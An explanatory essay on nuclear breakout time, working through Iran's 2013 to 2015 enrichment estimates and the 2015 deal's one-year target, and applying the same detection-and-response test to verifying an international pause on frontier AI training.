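# Breakout time: how long Iran needed for a bomb's worth of uranium, and how long a civilian AI cluster needs for a frontier training run

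## What breakout time measures

Breakout time is how long a state would need, from the day it decides to break the rules, to make a forbidden product with equipment it may lawfully run. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where the equipment is a uranium enrichment plant and the product is enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It became widely known through Iran, which concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (the Iran nuclear deal) with six world powers in 2015. The deal's limits on Iran's enrichment plants were meant to keep breakout time at a year or more. Researchers now ask the same question about artificial intelligence. If rival governments agreed to stop training more powerful AI models but kept their data centres running for ordinary customers, how long would one of those data centres need to produce a forbidden model, and would anyone notice in time?

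Breakout time measures capacity, not intention. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020) points out that every country has a breakout time, including countries whose leaders don't want a bomb. *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (Henderson, 2021) defines breakout as reaching weapons capability before diplomacy or military action can stop it. A breakout estimate is therefore useful only when compared with how long diplomacy or military action would take to work.

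### Uranium, and how much of it makes a bomb

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. Bombs need the lighter isotope, uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, according to the safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Enrichment raises that share.

Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it very fast, which pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall and leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so operators pipe many together into a cascade, in which each stage enriches the output of the one before. The uranium that enters the cascade is the feed, the enriched output is the product, and the depleted remainder is the tails, which Henderson puts at typically 0.3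 to 0.4% uranium-235. Analysts measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU), and a centrifuge's capacity in SWU a year.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), fuel for power reactors usually contains less than 5% uranium-235, and uranium for weapons contains about 90%. The IAEA classifies uranium below 20% as low-enriched and uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched. This distinction is a legal one, and the same centrifuges can make both kinds, given more passes through a cascade, which is why the breakout question arises. A state with a plant that enriches uranium for fuel has most of what it needs to make bomb material, and if it also holds a stock of partly enriched uranium, it has already done some of the enrichment.

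To define a bomb's worth of uranium, analysts use the IAEA's "significant quantity", which for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of contained uranium-235. The word "contained" is often left out, but it means that the 25 kg counts only the uranium-235. At 90% enrichment, the metal therefore weighs about 28 kg (25 divided by 0.9). The gas that leaves the centrifuges weighs about 40 kg because it also contains fluorine. Both conversions appear in *3. Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the 2015 deal from Harvard's Belfer Center.

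A table note in that chapter defines breakout time by 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium, which holds only 22.5 kg of uranium-235. The Arms Control Association refers to 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, which would hold only 5 kg of uranium-235 at the minimum enrichment of 20%. Heinonen (2015), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, gives about 27 kg of uranium in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. This is mostly harmless shorthand, but a tenth of a twelve-month estimate is about five weeks, so when two analysts disagree by a few weeks, it is worth checking whether they are using the same definition.

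Sources also disagree about what the quantity represents. Henderson calls it an approximate minimum for a bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to that reading, and to the looser one that it is simply the amount a bomb takes. The IAEA defines it as the amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", with an allowance for material lost in manufacture. The agency uses it as a planning figure to decide how often inspectors must visit. A skilled designer can make a bomb with less. The US Department of Energy assumes 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA assumes 8, and Moore notes that if the agency halved its plutonium figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that is already too small. Breakout estimates use the same convention, so they give the time needed to produce an agreed amount of material,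 and a state with a good design could have enough for a bomb sooner.

### The material, the weapon and the secret site

Breakout time covers only enriching enough uranium for a bomb, though people regularly take it for the time to a working bomb. After enrichment, the state still has to turn the uranium gas into a powder and then metal, shape the metal into a core, assemble the core with explosives and a detonation system, and, if it wants to use the bomb, fit it to a missile.

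Estimates for that remaining work run from weeks to years, mostly because estimators make different assumptions about what is ready beforehand. The IAEA allows one to three weeks to turn pure compounds of highly enriched uranium into finished metal components. It assumes that every workshop exists, that the state has rehearsed each process, and that the non-nuclear parts are built and tested. According to the Congressional Research Service, US intelligence thought at the time of the 2015 deal that Iran still had gaps in its knowledge and would need about a year for the weapon work. It also assumed Iran could do that work while the centrifuges were running, so the total was about one year, not two. A leaked Israeli assessment of June 2020, which the Arms Control Association cites, estimated six months for the material and about two years for the bomb.

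Breakout time is measured to the material, which is not yet a weapon, because enrichment is the part outsiders can count. It takes large halls full of machines, and inspectors can record their number and type. The later steps are easier to hide, and progress on them is harder to measure. The Arms Control Association accepts this but objects that stopping at the material makes the danger look closer than it is, and that governments can use the number to argue for a military strike. That seems right as a warning about how politicians use the number, but the material is still a reasonable endpoint because outsiders are mostly guessing about what happens after it.

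A secret route, which Heinonen calls "sneak-out", needs its own estimate. A state could build a complete hidden chain from the mine to the centrifuge, or it could make low-enriched uranium at a known plant and take it to a small undeclared site for the final enrichment. Nobody can work out how long this would take from the number of centrifuges in declared halls or the limits on them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the one-year figure of 2015 covered only declared facilities, and that the US government judged at the time that Iran was more likely to use covert ones. Measuring the declared route is still defensible, because a long breakout time is what makes that route unattractive. But this defence only works if somebody is also watching the mines, the centrifuge workshops and the imports, and breakout time does not measure how well they watch.

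### Training, inference and the chips they share

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by having chips run the model on data, compute how each weight should change to improve the output, apply the changes, and repeat this many times. During inference, the finished model answers users and its weights stay fixed. In notes comparing the two, Lockwood quotes the point that inference involves only forward passes, from input to output, and so needs less computing and less traffic between chips than training.

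Serving customers and training models use the same hardware. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development, divides a developer's computing among customers, research into stronger models and research into safety, and has all three "draw on the same chips". The parallel with the centrifuge is that a data centre lawfully serving customers can, with some rearrangement, train the forbidden model. The main physical difference between the two jobs is the network, since chips that train together have to exchange their corrections constantly. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) hope to use this difference by giving groups of chips an outside connection with enough bandwidth to send answers to users but too little for training.

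The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The research organisation Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Computing capacity is usually measured against the Nvidia H100, a chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. (Epoch AI uses 9.89×10^14 for the H800, the variant Nvidia made for China.) At its full rated speed, one H100 would need about 16,000 years for a run the size of Grok 4's, so developers spread the work over many thousands of chips.

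An H100-equivalent is the amount of other chips that matches one H100 in speed. The count depends on the numerical precision at which speed is measured, just as a uranium figure depends on whether it counts only the contained uranium. Epoch AI's data on chip sales compare chips at 8-bit precision, so a chip that is unusually good at 8-bit work counts as more H100-equivalents than it would at 16 bits.

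No agency has set a significant quantity for AI. An agreement would have to pick a threshold in FLOP, though Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the size of a run is only sometimes a proxy for the danger of the model. A natural choice is a frontier training run, one as large as the largest known at the time, but that threshold would change over time. The IAEA's 25 kg has stood since 1980, and the physics behind it will not change. Better algorithms, however, let developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP every year, so a breakout time for AI applies only to a particular date.

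The distinctions from the uranium case carry over well enough. A finished run corresponds to the material, because someone still has to adapt the model and put it to use before it does any harm. But a finished model is a file, which is far easier to copy and hide than 28 kg of metal. Sneak-out corresponds to training on undeclared chips. It could also mean training spread over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that groups of around 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run.

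### The test

Two more quantities complete the picture. Detection latency is the time from the start of a violation to the moment the other parties have evidence of it that they trust. A rumour or an odd satellite picture does not end it. Response time is what those parties then need to decide on measures and carry them out, up to the point where the violation stops. An agreement holds only if

breakout time > detection latency + response time.

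In 2015, Heinonen described the buffer that a deal with Iran had to provide as detection time plus "action time". He added that both are hard to estimate because disputes over what counts as a breach can take months.

Suppose a hypothetical state has one declared enrichment plant and a breakout time of 180 days. Inspectors visit every 30 days and their laboratory needs another 20 days, so in the worst case other governments have the evidence on day 50. They need 100 days to debate, agree on a response and carry it out. The response therefore comes on day 150, 30 days before the plant could produce enough uranium for a bomb, and the agreement holds.

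If the state then doubles its centrifuges, with everyone's permission, breakout time falls to 90 days. The inspectors are as good as before, but when the material is ready on day 90, the other governments are only 40 days into their 100-day response. Better inspection would not be enough, because even with an alarm on the first morning, the response would take 100 days and the enrichment only 90. The other governments would have to act faster or get the plant cut back. The same arithmetic applies to chips and a training run.

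The sum assumes that a government first breaks the rules on the day it decides to cheat. But it can prepare extensively within the rules first, such as by training its operators or writing the software for the run, and every day this saves leaves other governments one day less to respond. Heinonen also describes a "creep-out", in which Iran would let its stock of low-enriched uranium grow slowly past the agreed level, so that it would have less enrichment left to do if it later raced for a bomb.

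Gan applies a version of the same test to an AI pause. The delay in detecting a secret advance plus the delay in responding must be less than the time the cheating country needs to catch up with the leader's frozen position. If the pause is due to end before the response would come, the months remaining in the pause replace that combined delay. Gan measures the time until the rival draws level, not until it completes a particular run. He also calculates how this catch-up time changes as both sides keep installing chips during the pause. In his worked scenario it is 12 months at the start, 8.6 months after a year of full compliance, and 5.7 months after two. A system that takes ten months to detect cheating therefore passes on the first day and fails a year later, even if nobody has cheated. The figures depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts, but growth in computing power is enough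 by itself to shorten the catch-up time.

Gan's model also separates stopping a breakout from deterring one. A government that fears being caught may never try, even where detection in time is far from certain. With payoffs that Gan says he invented for illustration, a 32% chance of timely detection is just enough to make cheating not worth it. At that detection rate, a government that tried anyway, because it judged its interests differently, would succeed 68% of the time.

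## Iran in 2013: how analysts got two to three months

In August 2013 Iran had 18,454 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1. Most were in a large hall at Natanz, and the rest were in a pilot plant there and a smaller plant under a mountain at Fordow. Roughly half were enriching uranium. Iran also held 6,774 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.5% and 186 kg enriched to nearly 20%. David Albright, who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, took these numbers from an IAEA report and presented them to senators that October. His testimony is in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Reversing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2014).

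Most Western analysts thought Iran could turn all this into one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium in two or three months. An apparently semi-official Iranian study put the time at 18 months or more, which Albright and Stricker rebutted in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon*. Both sides used the same physics but disagreed about which uranium Iran would start from, which machines it would use and how well those machines worked.

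### From natural uranium to one bomb's worth

Call the weights of the feed, product and tails F, P and T. No uranium appears or disappears in the plant, so the weights have to balance:

F = P + T

The uranium-235 has to balance as well. If x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each quantity, then

F·x_F = P·x_P + T·x_T

For one significant quantity at 90%, P is 27.78 kg. Natural uranium has x_F = 0.00711. Suppose the operators leave 0.4% in the tails, so x_T = 0.004. Solving the two equations for the feed gives

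F = P × (x_P − x_T) / (x_F − x_T) = 27.78 × 0.896 / 0.00311 = 8,003 kg

Eight tonnes of uranium go in, 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium comes out, and the other 7,975 kg leaves as tails.

The balances give the weights but not the effort. For that, physicists use a "value function", which gives each kilogram a score according to how thoroughly its two isotopes have been separated:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

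A half-and-half mixture scores zero, and the score rises as the uranium gets purer in either direction. Depleted uranium therefore scores high too, since it is nearly pure uranium-238. The separative work is the total score of what comes out minus the total score of what went in:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F)

Here V is 1.758 for the product, 5.473 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each value by the corresponding weight gives 49 + 43,650 − 38,965 = 4,734 SWU, or about 170 SWU per kilogram of product. A spreadsheet by the American physicist Richard Garwin, which Henderson's Washington Institute paper uses, gives the same result, 170.42 SWU per kilogram.

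The bomb material contributes only 49 to that sum. Almost all of the work goes into removing a little uranium-235 from each of several thousand kilograms of natural uranium, which is why a stockpile matters so much.

Heinonen uses a round 5,000 SWU for one significant quantity, which the formula gives when the tails contain 0.35% uranium-235. In his March 2015 fact sheet, he counted about 9,000 working IR-1 centrifuges and assumed each produced 1 SWU a year. At that rate, breakout from natural uranium would take 5,000/9,000 of a year, or six to seven months.

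The Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks Iran's nuclear programme, estimates that fuelling Iran's one power reactor, at Bushehr, takes about 100,000 SWU a year. The 9,000 machines, at their actual rate of production, would have taken 10.7 years to make one year's fuel. Although the plant was far too small to keep the reactor running, it could have made a bomb's worth of uranium in about half a year.

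### What the stockpile was worth

In 2013 Iran had no reason to start a breakout from natural uranium, because it had been enriching since 2007 and had kept much of the output. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) quotes the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser, who call low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work". To show how much work Iran had stored, the table repeats the calculation for richer feeds. Every row assumes 0.4% tails, 27.78 kg of product and 9,000 machines at 1 SWU a year each. "Nearly 20%" here means 19.75%.

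| Feed | Uranium needed | Work still to do | Share of total work already done | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 8,003 kg | 4,734 SWU | 0% | 6.3 months |
| 3.5% | 803 kg | 1,815 SWU | 62% | 2.4 months |
| Nearly 20% | 129 kg | 492 SWU | 90% | 20 days |
| 60% | 42 kg | 122 SWU | 97% | 5 days |

Enriching uranium to 3.5% takes well over half the work of reaching 90%, though people tend to assume it is only about 4% of the way there. The second column shows why. By the time uranium reaches 3.5%, the plant has already removed nine tenths of the material, and the centrifuges have only 800 kg left to process. At 20% they have 129 kg left, so the step from 20% to 90% takes the least work even though it covers the most percentage points.

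(Iran had no 60% uranium in 2013. For the stock it built up later, the physicist Rob Goldston puts the share of the work already done at 99%, two points above the table. Leaving richer tails in the final step would account for the difference.)

With 3.5% feed, the calculation gives 2.4 months, while Heinonen estimates three for the same case. He doesn't show his working, but he also estimates four to six weeks for twice as many machines. That implies eight to twelve weeks for 9,000, which puts his three months at the upper end of the range.

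The nearly-20% material was the most valuable kilogram for kilogram, but Iran didn't have quite enough of it. The 186 kg of gas held about 126 kg of uranium, including almost exactly 25 kg of uranium-235, and no plant recovers all of that. Albright estimated that a bomb would take 240 to 250 kg of gas, which was roughly Israel's red line. Iran stayed below that amount by turning some of the gas into an oxide for reactor fuel. Albright gave Iran some credit for this but pointed out that it could turn the oxide back into gas fairly easily unless it had first used the fuel in a reactor.

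Iran could use the richer stock for part of the bomb's uranium and the 3.5% stock for the rest. Albright estimated that, with every IR-1 running, this would take 1.0 to 1.6 months, compared with 1.9 to 2.2 months using only the 3.5% stock. The richer stock weighed less than 3% as much as the other, but using it shortened the estimate by roughly three weeks.

### How far each assumption moves the answer

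The 2.4 months above is a textbook figure, and every input to it was open to dispute.

Nobody outside Iran knew how much enrichment work an IR-1 centrifuge did. Heinonen gives an average of 0.75 to 1 separative work unit (SWU) a year per machine at Iran's two sites. Kemp (2013), a guest post on the Arms Control Wonk blog about goals for the Iran talks, uses 0.9, and the Wisconsin Project gets 0.79 from production records. Assuming 0.75 SWU instead of 1 raises the 2.4-month estimate to 3.2 months, and the time from natural uranium from 6.7 months to 8.9.

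The two governments' estimates were further apart than the analysts'. According to Heinonen and Henderson (2015), in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, Washington assumed that each machine produced 0.9 to 1.0 SWU, while Tehran assumed 0.66. In 2014 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the machines had a nominal output of over 3 SWU but produced less than 2 in practice. Heinonen and Henderson think he was measuring by the weight of the gas rather than the uranium in it, which would lower his figure to about 1.3. Starting from natural uranium, 9,000 machines would need ten months to produce enough for a bomb at 0.66 SWU each, or five months at 1.3.

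Analysts estimated the output of each centrifuge by dividing a plant's production by the number of machines in it. A low average could mean that the machines were poor, or that decent ones were being counted with broken ones nobody had replaced. The Wisconsin Project adds that Iran might have run more machines when inspectors were away, or deliberately reduced their output. A state in a hurry could fix some of these problems, so past averages slightly overstated how long a breakout would take.

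Operators can enrich uranium faster if they leave more uranium-235 in the waste, called tails, but they then need more feed. With natural uranium, raising the tails from 0.3% to 0.4% uranium-235 cuts the time for 9,000 machines from 7.1 months to 6.3. The effect is larger with enriched feed. *Coming Up Short*, a set of rough breakout calculations published online, uses 3.67% feed and very high tails of 1.5%, which reduces the work to about 40 separative work units (SWU) per kilogram of product. Garwin's spreadsheet gives 63 SWU for the same feed with 0.4% tails.

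With Iran's 3.5% feed, the same change shortens breakout time from 2.4 months to 1.5. It raises the feed needed from about 800 kg of uranium to about 1,230 kg, or some 1,800 kg of gas, and Iran had more than three times that. The large stockpile helped because most of the enrichment work had already been done. It also let Iran use more feed to finish sooner, which a state short of feed couldn't do.

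**Idle machines.** According to the Wisconsin Project's table of IAEA inspections, Iran was feeding uranium to 9,156 IR-1s at the main Natanz plant in both August 2012 and August 2013. Over that year, the number of IR-1s installed there but not being fed rose from 270 to 6,260. Albright thought most of the new ones were ready to run, and Heinonen says that using the idle machines would have cut the breakout time, starting with 3.5% enriched uranium, to between four and six weeks.

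Iran had also installed about 1,000 centrifuges of a newer type, the IR-2m, but never fed them uranium. Heinonen rates them at 5 SWU a year each and says they would have cut breakout times by another third. On his own numbers the cut is only a bit over a fifth (5,000 SWU added to 18,000), and on Albright's estimates it is nearer a tenth. Still, Kemp calculated that this small group had more than half the capacity of all the centrifuges then working at Natanz. He concluded that negotiators should limit total SWU a year, because a limit on the number of centrifuges would let Iran replace weak machines with strong ones.

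**Set-up time.** A plant arranged to make reactor fuel needs some changes before it can make weapons-grade uranium efficiently. Albright allowed at least two weeks for this, while the Iranian study put the minimum at six months. In reply, Albright and Stricker estimated that the whole changeover would take weeks, and noted that Iran's own nuclear officials had talked of doing the key step in about a day. Adding two weeks lengthens an estimate of 2.4 months by about a fifth but barely changes an estimate of a year.

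**Breakage and waste.** The formula assumes an ideal plant, in which no machine fails and no stage undoes the work of another. Iran's plants were far from ideal. ISIS and centrifuge specialists at the University of Virginia, including Houston Wood, spent several years building computer simulations of how Iran's equipment would perform in a breakout. Albright and Burkhard (2020) describe this work in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* and warn that simple ideal calculations greatly underestimate breakout time for a small and not very advanced programme like Iran's.

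Making 25 kg of 90% uranium, the amount ISIS used, from 3.5% feed with 0.4% tails takes about 1,630 SWU under the ideal formula. All 18,454 IR-1s, at 0.75 to 1 SWU each a year, would do that in 1.1 to 1.4 months. Albright's estimate for the same case is 1.9 to 2.2 months, roughly 0.8 months longer. He didn't tell the senators whether his figures included the two weeks of set-up. If they did, set-up explains about half of the gap, and losses explain the rest.

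Analysts had disagreed about Iran's breakout time since at least 2011. Gregory Jones, who had written fifteen papers on Iran's centrifuges, calculated that Iran could produce its first bomb's worth of uranium at Natanz in as little as two months, and he defended that figure in *Recalibrating Tehran's Nuclear Breakout Capability* (Jones, 2011). ISIS estimated at least six months. In *Debunking Gregory Jones Again*, Albright and Walrond (2011) objected that he had relied entirely on a separative work calculator, which does the same kind of calculation as the one above. Their objection was reasonable, but two years later, when Iran had installed far more centrifuges and had a larger stock of enriched uranium, ISIS's own estimate was below two months.

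The Wisconsin Project assumes a finished core of 16 kg, the amount in a design that Saddam Hussein's Iraq had worked on. It allows for a 20% loss in processing, so the plant has to make 20 kg instead of 27.78 kg. With 3.5% feed and 1% tails, this takes 955 SWU, or 1.6 months for 9,000 machines. From natural uranium, the Wisconsin Project gets 6.8 months, practically the same as Heinonen's estimate. However, it assumes less uranium per bomb and weaker machines, and these two differences happen to cancel out.

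### From eighteen months to two

Albright and Stricker's reply to the Iranian study is useful because they changed one assumption at a time. They accepted the study's estimate that 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges would produce 6,860 to 10,800 SWU a year, though they thought the low end more likely. The study's estimate for the enrichment itself was 12 to 18 months.

The study started with 6,000 SWU for a bomb's worth from natural uranium, which is on the high side but fits tails of a little over 0.2%. It then raised the figure to 10,000 SWU to allow for inefficiency. But the output per machine already included that inefficiency, so the study had counted it twice. Going back to 6,000 SWU lowered the estimate to between 6.7 and 10.5 months.

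Next the analysts assumed that Iran would start with its stock of 3.5% enriched uranium instead of natural uranium, which cut the enrichment work to about a third and the time to 2.2 to 3.5 months. Then they counted the 9,000 idle IR-1 centrifuges as well, which halved the time to 1.1 to 1.8 months. Finally they added some weeks for set-up, which brought the estimate to roughly two to three months.

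Changing the feed shortened the estimate the most, by two thirds. Correcting the double counting and adding the idle machines each cut it by somewhat less than half. The assumption that Iran would start from natural uranium is also the hardest of the Iranian assumptions to defend, because a state racing to build a bomb before anyone can stop it would not leave several tonnes of partly enriched uranium in storage. The other assumptions are easier to defend, since Iran's machines may have been worse than Washington believed and its technicians might have needed longer to rearrange the plant.

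Albright and Stricker call their numbers "back of the envelope". They assumed that starting with enriched uranium saves as much work as the ideal formula predicts, which Albright elsewhere treats as too optimistic for Iranian plants. Their answer was still close to those from the detailed simulations, partly because they used a low figure for centrifuge output that already included many of the losses.

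### The estimates of 2012 to 2014

ISIS published its main estimate of 2012 in October. It estimated that Iran would have needed at least two to four months to produce a bomb's worth of uranium at Natanz using both of its stocks, according to excerpts in *Iran's Enrichment Pace*, from the United States Institute of Peace. ISIS said it gave a range because its knowledge of Iran's plants was limited, and that the whole range was its best estimate of the minimum time. A real breakout could take longer because of the problems Iran's programme regularly ran into. At Fordow, where Iran was running far fewer machines, ISIS thought a bomb's worth would take at least 21 months, The Forward reported.

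A month later, Critical Threats (2012), a project of the American Enterprise Institute, estimated that the main Natanz plant would need 4 to 10.5 weeks to produce 25 kg. The top of that range, which allowed for enrichment in several separate steps, overlaps with the ISIS figure, but the bottom is half of ISIS's minimum.

The table lists the main estimates for the plants as they stood from 2012 until the nuclear deal. Heinonen wrote in 2015, but he was describing much the same equipment, because an interim agreement of November 2013 had kept the number of centrifuges almost unchanged.

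| Source | Date | Feed | Machines counted | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIS, excerpted by USIP | October 2012 | 3.5% and nearly 20% | Natanz | At least 2 to 4 months |
| Albright to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee | October 2013 | 3.5% and nearly 20% | All IR-1s | 1.0 to 1.6 months |
| Albright, same testimony | October 2013 | 3.5% only | All IR-1s | 1.9 to 2.2 months |
| Estimates cited by Kemp | October 2013 | No 20% stock | Not given | Under 2 months |
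| John Kerry, US Secretary of State | April 2014 | Not given | Not given | About 2 months |
| Albright and Stricker | 2014 | 3.5% only | All IR-1s | 2 to 3 months |
| Heinonen | March 2015 | 3.5% only | 9,000 IR-1s | 3 months |
| Heinonen | March 2015 | 3.5% only | 18,000 IR-1s | 4 to 6 weeks |

ISIS's estimate roughly halved between 2012 and 2013 because Iran had installed thousands more centrifuges and ISIS now counted the idle ones, including those at Fordow. Albright's two figures from October 2013 differ because only one includes Iran's stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20%. Kemp left that stock out because he expected negotiators to get rid of it. He also listed factors that a simple calculation omits, such as the time needed to adjust the plant and the centrifuges that crash during that work, and called his charts "the most efficient credible case".

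Heinonen and ISIS both arrived at two to three months, but from very different assumptions. Heinonen's headline figure counts only the centrifuges already working and makes no visible allowance for set-up. ISIS counted twice as many centrifuges, then made a large deduction for the imperfections of real plants. When Heinonen counts all 18,000, his estimate is about half of ISIS's for the same feed. So the two agreed less than their matching numbers suggest. Still, nobody who started from the 3.5% stock got much beyond three months. An analyst had to assume natural uranium feed to get to half a year, and add several doubtful assumptions to reach 18 months.

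The US government's method is less clear. Kerry gave senators the two-month figure in April 2014 and called it public knowledge. In the excerpts in Iran Watch's *Secretary of State John Kerry's Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (2014), he used the usual definition, material for one weapon, but did not give the feed, output or number of centrifuges behind the figure. Albright and Stricker reasonably treated his figure as confirmation of theirs, but both estimates relied on the same IAEA inspection reports, so his was not a fully independent check.

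President Obama repeatedly gave a longer estimate of about a year, because he was counting the time to a finished weapon rather than to enough uranium for one. In October 2013, within days of Albright's testimony, he said Iran was "a year or more away" from being able to produce a nuclear weapon and called this more conservative than Israel's estimate (Reuters, *Obama says Iran a year or more from nuclear weapon capability*, 2013). He had given a similar figure that March, and the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran nuclear program* explained then that it covered the time to a finished weapon that Iran could deliver. Leon Panetta, the defence secretary, had also spoken in 2012 of having about a year to act. In AFP's *Iran could make the bomb within 10 months*, Albright estimated that building a weapon would take eight to ten months once the uranium was ready. Adding two months for the uranium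 gives ten months to a year, so Obama's estimate is roughly consistent with Kerry's two months.

Albright told the senators that breakout times in autumn 2013 were still long enough for inspectors to notice and for a military strike to stop the work, but he worried that they were getting shorter. If Iran kept installing centrifuges at the same rate, he expected that by mid-2014 it could make enough uranium for a bomb or two before the IAEA detected anything.

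The interim agreement prevented that. Iran stopped making nearly-20% uranium, and it diluted its stock of the gas or turned it into oxide. ISIS's central estimate of breakout time rose from about one month in late 2013 to about two by the middle of 2014, even though Iran had not removed any centrifuges from the main hall at Natanz.

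## The 2015 nuclear deal: why the target was one year

The six powers wanted a permanent deal to give them much more than two months' warning, and they settled on a year. According to the Wisconsin Project's *What Does a One-Year Breakout Really Mean?*, the first person to mention that figure prominently was Gary Samore, in January 2014, soon after he left his post as President Obama's coordinator on weapons of mass destruction. Samore told a Bloomberg interviewer that a year's notice would give the United States "more than enough time to destroy the facility", and that he thought the White House would accept a deal on those terms.

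The US government took longer to commit to one year. In April 2014 testimony excerpted by Iran Watch, Kerry said six to twelve months would be "significantly more" than two months, but he wouldn't say what he would settle for. By October he was asking for "a minimum of a year". Early in 2015 the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called a one-year minimum the six powers' "key red line". That April the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, a physicist who had negotiated the technical terms, called it "an absolute, unshakeable requirement" (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest*, 2015).

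### What had to fit into the year

According to the Center for American Progress' *Nuclear Negotiations with Iran Reach a Decision Point* (2015), other governments would need the year to work out whether Iran was trying to build a bomb, decide how to stop it, and carry out that decision. Einhorn, who advised the State Department on nuclear proliferation until 2013, described the likely steps in more detail in *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (2014).

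If the evidence was ambiguous, the IAEA and others would first try to clarify it. Diplomats would privately press Iran to stop. The IAEA's board would meet and perhaps refer the matter to the UN Security Council, which would debate sanctions or the use of force. Meanwhile, the United States and other countries would impose their own sanctions. Einhorn thought these steps could take many months. He saw a case for allowing that time because a military strike would have more support abroad if everything else had visibly failed.

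Einhorn didn't say how many weeks each step would take, and neither did Samore, Kerry or Moniz in the statements above. Einhorn wrote that there was "no definite answer" to how long the breakout time should be, and that the choice would ultimately be "a political judgment". His range of six to twelve months came from discussion among experts outside government. He thought a shorter time might be enough if Iran expected inspectors to catch any cheating early and expected severe punishment for it.

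Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014) calls the measure "arbitrary and highly political". That is about half right, because nobody seems to have derived the year by adding up the steps, and a target of ten or fourteen months would have been just as easy to defend. But once the negotiators had chosen a year, they could calculate which limits on Iran's plants would produce it. Moniz told reporters that the US side could "shift around a little bit" between the number of centrifuges and the size of the uranium stock, as long as breakout time stayed at a year.

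Obama explained the purpose of the year in a National Public Radio interview quoted in Endtime's *State Dep't Clarifies Obama's 'Muddled' Words on Iran Nuclear Breakout Time*. If Iran decided to "kick out all the inspectors, break the seals and go for a bomb", he said, "we'd have over a year to respond". In his example, everyone knows about the violation on the first day, so the whole year is available for a response. A state that kept its inspectors and deceived them would leave less time to respond.

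### The IAEA's deadlines

The IAEA already had a general method for deciding how quickly its inspectors should notice missing nuclear material. It starts from "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The one to three weeks mentioned earlier for compounds of highly enriched uranium is one such estimate.

The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines detection time as the longest time that may pass before the agency discovers that material has been removed, and says this should roughly match the conversion time. The agency then sets a "timeliness goal" for each kind of material, which determines how often inspectors visit.

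| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxide or another compound | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The goals are looser for a country where the agency has concluded that nobody is hiding nuclear material. When planning how many items to measure, inspectors aim for a 90% chance of detecting a missing significant quantity at the "high" level of effort and a 20% chance at the "low" level. The current edition of the IAEA glossary describes detection time more cautiously, as an estimate of the time available, for use in planning inspections.

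Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, checked the IAEA's conversion times against the history of the Hiroshima bomb and concluded that Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts in nine days or less. He therefore accepted the agency's estimate of 7 to 10 days for turning metal into bomb parts, but was puzzled that its goal for detecting a diversion of metal was a month. A state that removed the metal just after an inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the detection deadline. He also thought a month was far too short for diplomacy, since the IAEA's staff would barely have time to write a report for their board. In practice, the agency inspected less often than its goals required because it lacked money and member countries resisted.

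The one-year goal for low-enriched uranium is even less suited to a country with a large centrifuge plant. It is based on a conversion time of three to twelve months, but by 2013 Iran could have enriched its 3.5% stock to weapons grade in about two months. Cochran quotes the safeguards expert Marvin Miller, who points out that a centrifuge plant typically reaches full production within hours of being reconfigured. The older gaseous diffusion plants took months.

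Monthly inspections can catch a breakout too late or miss it entirely. Suppose a plant can break out in six weeks and inspectors come every 30 days. If the operators start just after a visit, the inspectors find out on day 30, and other governments have 12 days to stop them. If breakout takes only four weeks, the uranium is ready before the inspectors come back. In *Stopping an Undetectable Iranian Bomb*, Albright, Dubowitz and Kittrie (2013) called the point at which a country can finish before it is detected "critical capability". According to UPI (2013), the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) asked that summer for at least two inspections a week.

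Two inspections a week would have made detection quick enough, but governments would still have had only a few weeks to respond. The IAEA's method allows no time for a response, because it treats the bomb-maker's speed as fixed and calculates when inspectors have to arrive. The 2015 negotiators could change that speed, so they arranged for quick detection and also lengthened the time Iran would need.

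The deal let inspectors monitor Fordow continuously, watch the centrifuge factories, track the uranium supply from the mines onwards, and ask to visit undeclared sites. Moniz said that any dispute over access would end "way inside the year", and that a refusal after that would count as a breach.

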